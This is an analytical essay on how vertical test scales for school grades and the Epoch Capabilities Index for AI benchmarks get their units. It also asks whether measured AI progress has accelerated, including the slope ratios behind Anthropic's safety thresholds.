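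The choice between Thurstone and item response theory doesn't fully explain the dispute either. Williams, Pommerich and Thissen (1998), in *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods*, applied three versions of Thurstone's approach to mathematics tests in North Carolina. The spread of scores generally shrank with grade in one version, grew slightly in another, and followed no consistent trend in the third or under item response theory. Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, had suggested that harder questions may also be more complex, which could cause the spread to shrink. Tong and Kolen describe how the developers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills decided in advance that growth should slow and the spread should widen, then built the scale to match.

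Ballou asked 108 staff and graduate students in his department to compare two pupils. One can answer two of seven simple arithmetic questions, and the other can answer two of seven questions on topics such as fractions, algebra and solid geometry. Which of them has to learn more mathematics to answer all seven? On a Rasch scale, both need the same increase in ability, but only 15 respondents said the two had to learn the same amount. Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said it couldn't be determined. Ballou doesn't treat this as a scientific survey, but it suggests that what people mean by learning more mathematics often differs from what the scale measures.

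### The Black-White reading gap

Earlier research had found that Black children in the United States start school with reading scores only modestly below those of white children, and that the gap then widens quickly. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked how much of this widening depends on the test's scale. They measured the gap in each grade as the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade.

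One of Bond and Lang's datasets, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, followed 11,414 children who started kindergarten in 1998. The other came from a survey of mothers and their children and had about 2,800 scores per grade on the Peabody reading test. For each dataset, they used a computer to search for the transformations that made the gap grow least and most without changing the order of the scores. They searched polynomials of degree up to six, which allowed many possible shapes. They also looked for the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones.

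| Test and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Childhood, original | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Early Childhood, least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| Early Childhood, most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| Early Childhood, best prediction | 0.47 | 0.73 | +0.26 |
| Peabody, original | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Peabody, least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
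| Peabody, most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |
| Peabody, best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The same answers on the Peabody test are therefore compatible both with a gap that grows by more than half a standard deviation and with one that nearly disappears. The scales that produce these extremes consist of a few large jumps with almost nothing in between. Bond and Lang point out that this isn't absurd for young readers, who may differ mainly in whether they can recognise letters, recognise words or understand a text. The scale that predicts best on the Peabody test is much more ordinary, and the gap shrinks slightly on it. However, 18% of third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, so their values on this scale are extrapolations.

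The test also limits how large a gap can appear. Most of the Early Childhood scores at the start of kindergarten were bunched together. Even if Black children had received all the lowest scores and white children all the highest, the gap would have been only 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 in third grade. When Bond and Lang gave each rank its kindergarten score in every grade, the gap rose only from 0.40 to 0.44 by the end of first grade, and then to 0.62 by the end of third grade. They concluded that the scale probably produced the growth up to first grade and part of the later growth.

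### Growth within a grade and the ranking of teachers

A much milder change of scale can also matter. Ballou took mathematics scores for 98,760 pupils in grades 2 to 8 in a southern state and rescaled them along a slightly bent curve so that the median pupil gained the same amount each year. He then compared how much pupils at different levels had to gain to keep their rank. Between grades 2 and 3, a pupil at the 90th percentile needed 0.95 times the gain of a pupil at the 10th on the original scale, and 7.9 times on the new one. A teacher with many strong pupils could therefore look much better on one scale than on the other.

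With data from another district, Ballou rated 237 fifth-grade mathematics teachers in two ways. The usual method estimates how many points a teacher adds to pupils' scores. The alternative uses only the order of scores, counting how often a teacher's pupils outscore pupils elsewhere in the district who had similar scores the year before. Of the 59 teachers in the top quarter on one measure, 47 were also in the top quarter on the other. But for one teacher in ten, the two rankings differed by at least 45 places. Some of these differences would remain even if the test's units were perfectly equal, because a very large gain by one pupil can raise a teacher's rating under the first method, while the second gives more weight to smaller gains by many pupils.

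### What survives rescaling

Test makers have a practical defence. Yen accepted in 1986 that "choosing the right scale is not an option" and argued that users should instead choose the best scale for a particular purpose. Many purposes don't require a vertical scale, and the Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* argues that judging schools is one of them. Some findings also stay the same whichever reasonable scale a researcher uses.

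Comparing the share of each group that scores above each possible score identifies some of these findings. If group A's share is larger than group B's at every score, A has the higher average under every order-preserving transformation. If A's share is larger at some scores and B's at others, some order-preserving transformation can reverse the order of the averages.

Other findings call for bounds. A researcher chooses a set F of transformations that seem acceptable, calculates the result D(f) for each transformation f in the set, and reports the lowest and highest values:

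min D(f) ≤ D ≤ max D(f), for f in F.

If both bounds are positive, the direction of the finding doesn't depend on which scale in the set is right. In the Early Childhood data, the growth of the gap lies between 0.05 and 0.64 standard deviations, so the gap grows on every scale in the set, but the amount is very uncertain. On the Peabody test, even the direction is uncertain. In a follow-up that tied scores to adult outcomes, Bond and Lang themselves called bounds based only on the order of scores uninformative.

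One result in their data was more stable. After they adjusted for a few background characteristics, such as family income, family education and the number of children's books at home, the gap at the start of kindergarten was close to zero on all four Early Childhood scales. By third grade it was between 0.17 and 0.31. This is good evidence that background accounts for most of the initial gap, but these figures aren't true bounds because they chose the extreme scales using the unadjusted gap.

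The slowing of growth with age looks robust too. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) describes eight scales built from the same Colorado reading tests, and growth slows on all of them. Dadey and Briggs (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments*, compared the scales of 16 states and found that growth tended to slow in 15 for reading and 14 for mathematics. They found little sign that the spread of scores shrank in higher grades. But the gains varied widely in size. Between grades 5 and 6, average growth in mathematics ranged from 0.06 standard deviations in one state to 0.84 in another.

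But all of these scales rely on item response theory. The slowdown disappears on Ballou's new scale and in grade equivalents, both of which make median growth constant by design. Agreement between several scales is convincing only if they differ in the assumption that is in doubt.

### Joining AI benchmarks of rising difficulty

AI benchmarks can form the same kind of chain, with generations of models in place of school grades and benchmarks in place of questions. Suppose researchers tested models from 2023 and 2024 on benchmark P, and models from 2024 and 2025 on a harder benchmark, Q. The 2024 models scored one unit of log-odds higher than the 2023 models on P, and the 2025 models scored one unit higher than the 2024 models on Q. If success rises equally steeply with ability on both benchmarks, the models improved by the same amount each year. If it rises twice as steeply on Q, they improved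 half as much in the second year as in the first. Researchers have to rely on the 2024 models to find out which is true, because only those models were tested on both benchmarks.

The problems from school testing also apply to AI capability scores. Progress may look larger on a benchmark designed for newer models than on one designed for older models. Harder benchmarks may require several skills at once, as Yen suspected of harder school questions. One developer's lead over another could also shrink in index points while growing in months, as the differences between the teenage boys shrank in centimetres but grew in years.

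AI researchers could also report bounds. For the earlier comparison of GPT-4, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, they would report that yearly progress changed by a factor of between 0.98 and 13. The lower bound is below 1, so the comparison alone can't establish that progress sped up.

AI researchers have far less data than publishers of school tests, who can try each set of questions on thousands of pupils. An AI index may combine only dozens of benchmarks, and few models reach the frontier in any year. Each benchmark contains many questions, which makes its score more precise, but those questions often share a format and a purpose, so they can't replace a larger number of independent tests. Thurstone's method also has no close equivalent for AI. The models released in a year are a small selection that companies chose to build, and there is no reason to expect their abilities to follow a bell curve.

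AI researchers have an advantage over school testers because a developer can keep an old model unchanged and give it a new test years later, so every generation of models can answer the same questions. Tong and Kolen describe a similar design for schools, in which pupils in all grades take one test that spans the whole range. This design makes the order of the grades easier to establish, but the distances between them still depend on the mix of questions or on an assumed curve.

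School test designers can also choose topics based on the curriculum, regardless of last year's scores. AI benchmark designers often write a new test because models have done well on the old one, so model performance affects the spacing of the tests.

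## How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units

No single benchmark can distinguish both among the models of 2023 and among today's best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore links benchmarks of different difficulty, much as publishers of school tests link the tests for neighbouring grades. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind.

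### From benchmark scores to capability numbers

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every benchmark. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks itself and collected the other results from outside sources. To ensure that the benchmarks had enough models in common, the team left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

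The method assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, except that a whole benchmark replaces a question and the slope replaces the question's discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

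A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones, measured by the sum of squared errors. A small penalty on large values, known as regularisation, discourages extreme estimates. The search sets 253 free values, with only about five scores for each. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so the researchers did not build in the index's steady rise over time.

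A benchmark's slope shows how quickly its scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
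| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Ten ECI points multiply the odds by | 2.2 | 8.2 |

As the last row shows, ten ECI points multiply the odds by a factor that depends on the benchmark's slope, whereas 100 Elo points always multiply the odds by the same factor.

### The zero, the unit and the current scores

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix a zero and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. One unit of capability was then the gain that raises the log-odds of a model's expected score on WinoGrande by 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

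When these figures are converted to the public scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, one unit equals about 24 points and GPT-4 gets a score of 125. That is close to its published score of 126.2, although Epoch AI has since added data and changed the fitting method.

The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values, rather than a single best value, for each capability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Its published score is the average of the plausible values for its capability, with a 90% interval. o3, for example, scores 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Epoch AI calculates all the intervals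 on the assumption that the logistic curve is correct, so they don't include any uncertainty about whether the units are equal.

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. The index has no maximum, and a record doesn't show how close a model is to any particular standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

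### Can the scores show which curve is right?

Epoch AI claims that a ten-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about, such as time horizons, need not be linear in ECI points.

On any one benchmark, a gain of ten ECI points always adds the same amount to a model's log-odds. On ARC-AGI, ten points take a model from 50% to 89%, and another ten take it to 98.5%. These two gains are equally impressive only if the logistic curve is the right one.

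Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for simplicity. They wanted scores to rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except near 0% and 100%, where the curve flattens. As a check, they refitted the data with a clipped line, which rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. On scores left out of the fit, the clipped line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, and both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. On the scores used for fitting, the logistic curve's squared error was about 1.4% smaller.

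The fit therefore gives little reason to prefer one curve over the other, but the choice can change the size of the capability gaps between models. Suppose that four models score 50%, 70%, 90% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. For a fair comparison, let the straight line be as steep as the logistic curve is at 50%. A model that scores p then has a capability, relative to the benchmark's difficulty, of ln(p/(1 − p)) on the logistic curve and 4(p − 0.5) on the straight line.

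| Step in score | Capability gap, logistic curve | Capability gap, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 70% to 90% | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 90% to 98% | 1.69 | 0.32 |

The logistic curve makes each gain larger than the one before, while the straight line makes the last gain less than half as large as the others. If the developer had released these models a year apart, analysts using the same four scores could disagree about whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

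The index's broad trend would probably look similar with a straight line instead of a logistic curve, though the gaps between closely ranked models could change noticeably. The two nearly agree in the middle, where going from 35% to 65% takes 1.24 units on the logistic curve and 1.20 on the straight line. Most models score in the middle range on some benchmarks, and the index measures large differences in capability by linking many of these ranges.

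The trend also doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of benchmarks, the yearly gain at the frontier was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. But all of these fits used the logistic curve, so they don't show whether the trend depends on that choice.

Much larger changes to the scale leave the fit exactly as good if the curve changes to match. Renumbering each capability C as S = 2^((C − 130)/5), which doubles every five points, and each difficulty D as T in the same way, turns the formula into

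expected score = S^β / (S^β + T^β), where β = 5α / ln 2.

On the new scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1, GPT-5 scores 16 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 446. The step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 29 times as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, compared with 1.2 times as large on the ECI. Both scales predict the same benchmark scores.

Additive conjoint measurement can't supply the units either, because the benchmarks' order of difficulty differs between models. According to the fitted curves, a model at 140 does worse on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while a model at 150 does worse on WeirdML.

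The formula also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, except that the curve can be shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why scores on geography photos, competition mathematics and software repair should all rise with capability in the same way. Without that assumption, the scores would support only a ranking of models, as in Mokken scaling.

### The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5

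In a version of the analysis that included data from before 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was therefore about 0.6 units, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0. This is one of the index's more surprising results, because many users found GPT-5 the less impressive advance.

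Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users had already seen much of the improvement. The estimates for the oldest models are also less reliable because few benchmark results exist for them.

How much change people notice could also depend on what they use models for. Someone who mostly asks for help with emails may have been satisfied with GPT-4 and noticed little change since, while someone who works on competition mathematics would have noticed a lot. Users also judge models by speed and price, which the index leaves out.

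Still, this is a rare case in which people have compared two large gaps without using the index, and they ranked the gaps in the opposite order. If "impressive" means what users find impressive, their judgement counts against Epoch AI's claim that the scale is linear. A fairly mild change of scale would remove the disagreement. Taking the natural logarithm of the three capability values keeps the models in order and makes the steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. A transformation that compresses high values slightly more would make the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 the larger one.

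Because the raw numbers mean little to most people, Ho and colleagues suggest describing gaps in terms of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that measure, o1-mini is about half a step above GPT-4. The comparison is familiar, but readers can't infer from it that another step of the same size would feel the same. They also can't use it to predict which tasks a model two steps beyond GPT-5 could do, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

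### Whole benchmarks treated as single questions

Item response theory usually works with right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to cover a wide range of subjects and difficulties.

An average score can hide an uneven mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of −3 and the other half have a difficulty of 3, and success on each question follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1. A model has to gain 3.3 units of capability to improve from 40% to 60%, because it already answers most of the easy questions correctly and still fails most of the hard ones. It needs only 1.7 more units to improve from 60% to 80%. A single logistic curve for the whole benchmark would make the second step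 about 1.2 times as large as the first, when it is about half as large.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key cause a similar problem. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly scores 90%. The logistic curve then treats that model as if it still had room to improve.

Counting benchmarks instead of questions also affects how much weight each subject gets. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions, but it contributes one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The weight of mathematics in the index therefore depends partly on how many separate mathematics benchmarks people publish. The current method allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others, but that doesn't solve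 this problem.

### Benchmarks written for current models

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so its choice of tests depends partly on what recent models can do.

The top of the scale is uncertain because most models score near zero on a hard benchmark when it is new. The curve is almost flat there, so a wide range of difficulties would fit the results about equally well. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks were probably too high. Because the method fits all the data together, later results on these benchmarks can slightly change the scores of older models.

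The mix of subjects can change too. Suppose that each year's best model improves by 3 units in coding and by 1 unit in everything else. An index that gives coding half the weight would rise by about 2 units a year. If interest in coding led designers to write many new coding benchmarks, and coding's weight grew to 80%, the index would rise by about 2.6 units a year even though the models were improving no faster. Whether this is a distortion depends on the purpose of the index. If difficult work relies more on coding than easy work does, the new mix might be a better guide to how useful the models are.

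Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading AI companies had reported in their announcements with benchmarks that they hadn't. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that both groups were similarly difficult. Models' capabilities were 0.12 units higher when measured on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result isn't strong evidence that companies had inflated their scores. It also doesn't rule out a small effect, since each group contained only about ten benchmarks.

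### More than one kind of ability

A single capability score makes most sense if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, and they usually do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But these figures can overstate the correlation among current models. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so scores on benchmarks that cover a long period will tend to correlate.

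In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the index's data with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its substantial weights all had the same sign, so it looked like a measure of general capability.

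A weaker second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and doing office tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models had the five highest scores, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 had the lowest score. Ho and colleagues saw similar differences in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

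Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on all tasks, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers work on all of these abilities. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, though Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for separate abilities. If the abilities are separate, a ten-point gain in 2024 and a ten-point gain in 2026 could consist of quite different improvements.

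The dominant factor may also reflect model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that standard factor models of OpenLLM Leaderboard results produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size. Kearns proposed a model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores with some measurement error. This model fitted better and no longer produced the dominant factor. Larger language models may well be more capable in general, but a factor that mainly tracks size provides little evidence about which abilities have improved.

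Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single capability score can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

A 2026 extension of the index therefore scored each test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and included groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models ranked above every human group on science, but human experts still led on abstract puzzles.

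This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same four abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. This version also keeps the logistic curve, so each of its four scales has the same problem with units as the original index.

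### Item response models of individual questions

Other researchers apply item response theory to models' answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues cite several examples from 2025, including *Lost in Benchmarks?* by Zhou and colleagues, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* by Truong and colleagues, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* by Li and colleagues.

Adaptive testing chooses each new question based on the answers so far. In the Rasch model, a question's information value is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This quantity also sets the slope of a percentage score. Nineteen questions that an AI model gets right half the time are therefore as informative as 100 questions that it gets right 95% of the time.

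Using results for individual questions would also solve some of the index's other problems. Splitting a benchmark in two would make no difference, since each question would still count once. Researchers could see whether a benchmark consists of separate groups of easy and hard questions, and whether some questions are unusually easy for one company's models. But Ho and colleagues could include many more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, because they needed only average scores.

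Researchers could select questions with nearly equal discriminations, so that the Rasch model fits and its units apply to every question in the set. But those units would still describe an AI model's odds of correctly answering the selected questions, and the selection might leave out important kinds of work because their questions didn't fit the Rasch model.

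## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

The ECI's units come from an assumed curve, so it gives little support to the claim that capability rises by equal amounts each year. The claim that progress has sped up depends less on the choice of scale. If a trend bends sharply, the ratio of the slopes just before and just after the bend is the same on every smooth scale that keeps the models in the same order. Epoch AI and METR have looked for such bends, and Anthropic's safety policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress.

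### Fitting two lines

To test for a speedup, an analyst picks a break date, fits a straight line to the best scores on each side of it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. The ratio depends partly on whether the second line has to start where the first one ends. Suppose a developer's models gain a steady 10 points a year, except that a much larger training run adds a one-off 5 points at the break. If the second line can start 5 points higher, its slope is 10 and the ratio is 1. If it has to start at the end of the first line, it has to be steeper to fit the later scores. With a year of evenly spaced releases, its slope is 17.5 points a year and the ratio is 1.75. After two years the ratio falls to about 1.4, because the jump matters less over a longer period. When the lines have to join, a recent jump can therefore look like a lasting change of pace until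 enough later models have appeared.

An analyst who tries many break dates and keeps the one with the largest ratio will find a speedup even in steady but noisy data. Taking the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first reasoning model, is safer, although analysts have usually seen the chart before they choose the event.

Random error limits how soon anyone could notice a change. If the frontier went from 14 points a year to 28, it would be 3.5 points above its old trend after three months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 extends about 1.6 points either side of its score, so a well-tested model could probably reveal a gap of that size. But models also scatter around the trend for other reasons, and frequent checking produces false alarms. Someone whose test wrongly reports a speedup 5% of the time, and who runs it after each of ten releases, has a 40% chance of at least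 one false alarm if the checks are independent. (Successive checks share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower.)

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI puts the break in the ECI trend in April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. The rates of 6 and 14 points mentioned earlier give a ratio of 2.3, but they come from separating non-reasoning models from reasoning models rather than splitting the data by date.

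The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 to estimate it, and warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. If the true rate before the break was 10 points a year, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one falls to 1.5. If it was 6, the ratio rises to 2.5.

METR's time horizon shows a smaller, later acceleration of 40% in October 2024. If the two scores were exact renumberings of each other, both would show the acceleration at the same date and by the same ratio. The difference could come from noise or from the different tasks and models behind each score. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

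The size of a speedup over a whole year depends heavily on the scale. Suppose that the ECI rises by 8 points in the year before a break and 15 in the year after. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles with every 5 points and is one hour at the break. The time horizon then grows by 40 minutes in the year before the break, from 20 minutes to an hour, and by 7 hours in the year after. The gain after the break is 1.9 times the gain before it in ECI points, but 10.4 times in hours. The last column of the table shows the result in hours if there is no break and the ECI rises by 15 points in both years.

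| Period compared on each side | Ratio in ECI points | Ratio in hours | Ratio in hours with no break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 month | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Shrinking towards zero | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Someone who fitted two straight lines to a chart of time horizons in hours could report an eightfold speedup even if the time horizon had doubled at a constant rate throughout.

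Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning tasks. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line on that measure means steady doubling, and only faster growth counts as acceleration.

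Epoch AI tested several curves, ranging from a single straight line to an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Another curve consists of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the curve's error in predicting scores over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in values between record-setting models so that more frequent releases aren't mistaken for faster progress.

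Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. On these three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, which included a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a slope two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. The data therefore support a speedup but don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

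WeirdML showed no speedup, and a single line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speedup. Epoch AI built the WeirdML index with the same kind of item response model as the mathematics index, which suggests that the method doesn't always produce a speedup.

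The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields, so they are easy to target with reinforcement learning. Developers have also deliberately worked on them. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Can new benchmarks bend the scale?

The amount of progress that one point on an index represents could change abruptly where harder benchmarks take over from easier ones, which would make a steady trend appear to change pace. This is a serious objection because developers and researchers introduced many new benchmarks in the same period in which the ECI began rising faster.

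In a hypothetical case, models improve by one unit of ability every year, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of success on the old benchmarks and 2 on the new ones. If the statistical fit estimates both slopes correctly, the index rises by one unit a year throughout. If it estimates the new benchmarks' slope as 1.5, the index rises by 1.33 units a year after the switch to them. If it estimates that slope as 1, the same as for the old benchmarks, the index rises by 2 units a year after the switch. The index's slope is then twice what it was before the switch, even though ability grew at a constant rate.

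Such mistakes are plausible because the fit has to estimate the new slopes from models tested on both sets of benchmarks, and the older of these models score near zero on the new set, where the curve is almost flat. A penalty on extreme values, like the one Ho and colleagues used, can also lower the steepest estimated slopes.

There is little evidence, however, that later benchmarks are steeper. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard should have a steep curve, because models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them within a narrow range of ability. A steep curve could explain why FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, but so could fast progress. Epoch AI estimates that ARC-AGI is more than twice as steep as WeirdML, although ARC-AGI is several years older.

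The choice of benchmarks could also hide a speedup. In posts on the forum LessWrong (*dprkay's Shortform*), dprkay (2026) suggests that indices like the ECI may tend towards straight lines because researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

Researchers could test the objection by giving the same benchmarks to models from before and after the break and calculating the slope ratio from those results alone. METR's time horizon comes close to this because METR tests models on one collection of tasks, and the time horizon trend also sped up. But a single collection can be uneven in places, and METR describes its trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". A second test would plot each benchmark's fitted slope against its release date. A third would simulate models that improve at a constant rate, test them on the same patchy set of benchmarks that real models took,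 and count how often the two-line fit gives a ratio of 1.9.

Comparing developers offers another check, because a corner in the scale would affect every developer's trend at the same score. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's trend on the ECI became about twice as steep in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. By then, Anthropic's models had reached a score of about 150, which OpenAI's had reached in August 2025. If a corner at 150 caused the bend in Anthropic's trend, OpenAI's trend should have bent there by the same factor.

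Both companies have since climbed from 150 to about 174. OpenAI took about 15 months, or 19 points a year, compared with 15 points a year for the frontier while OpenAI led it. Anthropic took just under 12 months, or 25 points a year, compared with about 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI's pace therefore rose by a factor of about 1.25 and Anthropic's by 1.8. Unless OpenAI's real progress slowed just as it passed 150, a corner there could explain only a factor of 1.25. That would leave Anthropic with a real speedup of about 1.4 times (1.8 divided by 1.25).

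This calculation uses only a few scores and ignores everything between the endpoints. Starting the earlier period with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 raises Anthropic's ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. Comparing how long the two companies took requires no assumption about units, because both covered the same range of the scale. Anthropic took about three quarters as long, but it was behind the other company for part of that range and could have learned from it.

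### Slope ratios in Anthropic's safety decisions

Anthropic fits its own index, the AECI, to a different set of benchmarks and includes models it hasn't released. In April 2026 it published slope ratios in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's earlier ones. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The ratios ran from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the break date. A late break leaves few models after it, so one unusually strong model can greatly change the slope of the second line. In a passage that appears in a forum thread started by andsoitis, Anthropic attributed the change to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the AI models of the time.

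Later models gave lower ratios than the top of that range. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and a card for one of the company's smaller Haiku models put it at about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also used the index to place an internal system called Model 2, which scored 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates this gap with about a month of progress but suspects this understates the capability of Model 2, which did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The conversion to time depends on how fast scores are rising. At the 29 points a year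 that dprkay gives for the recent AECI trend, a gain of 1.5 points would take less than three weeks.

The ratio matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automating the research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

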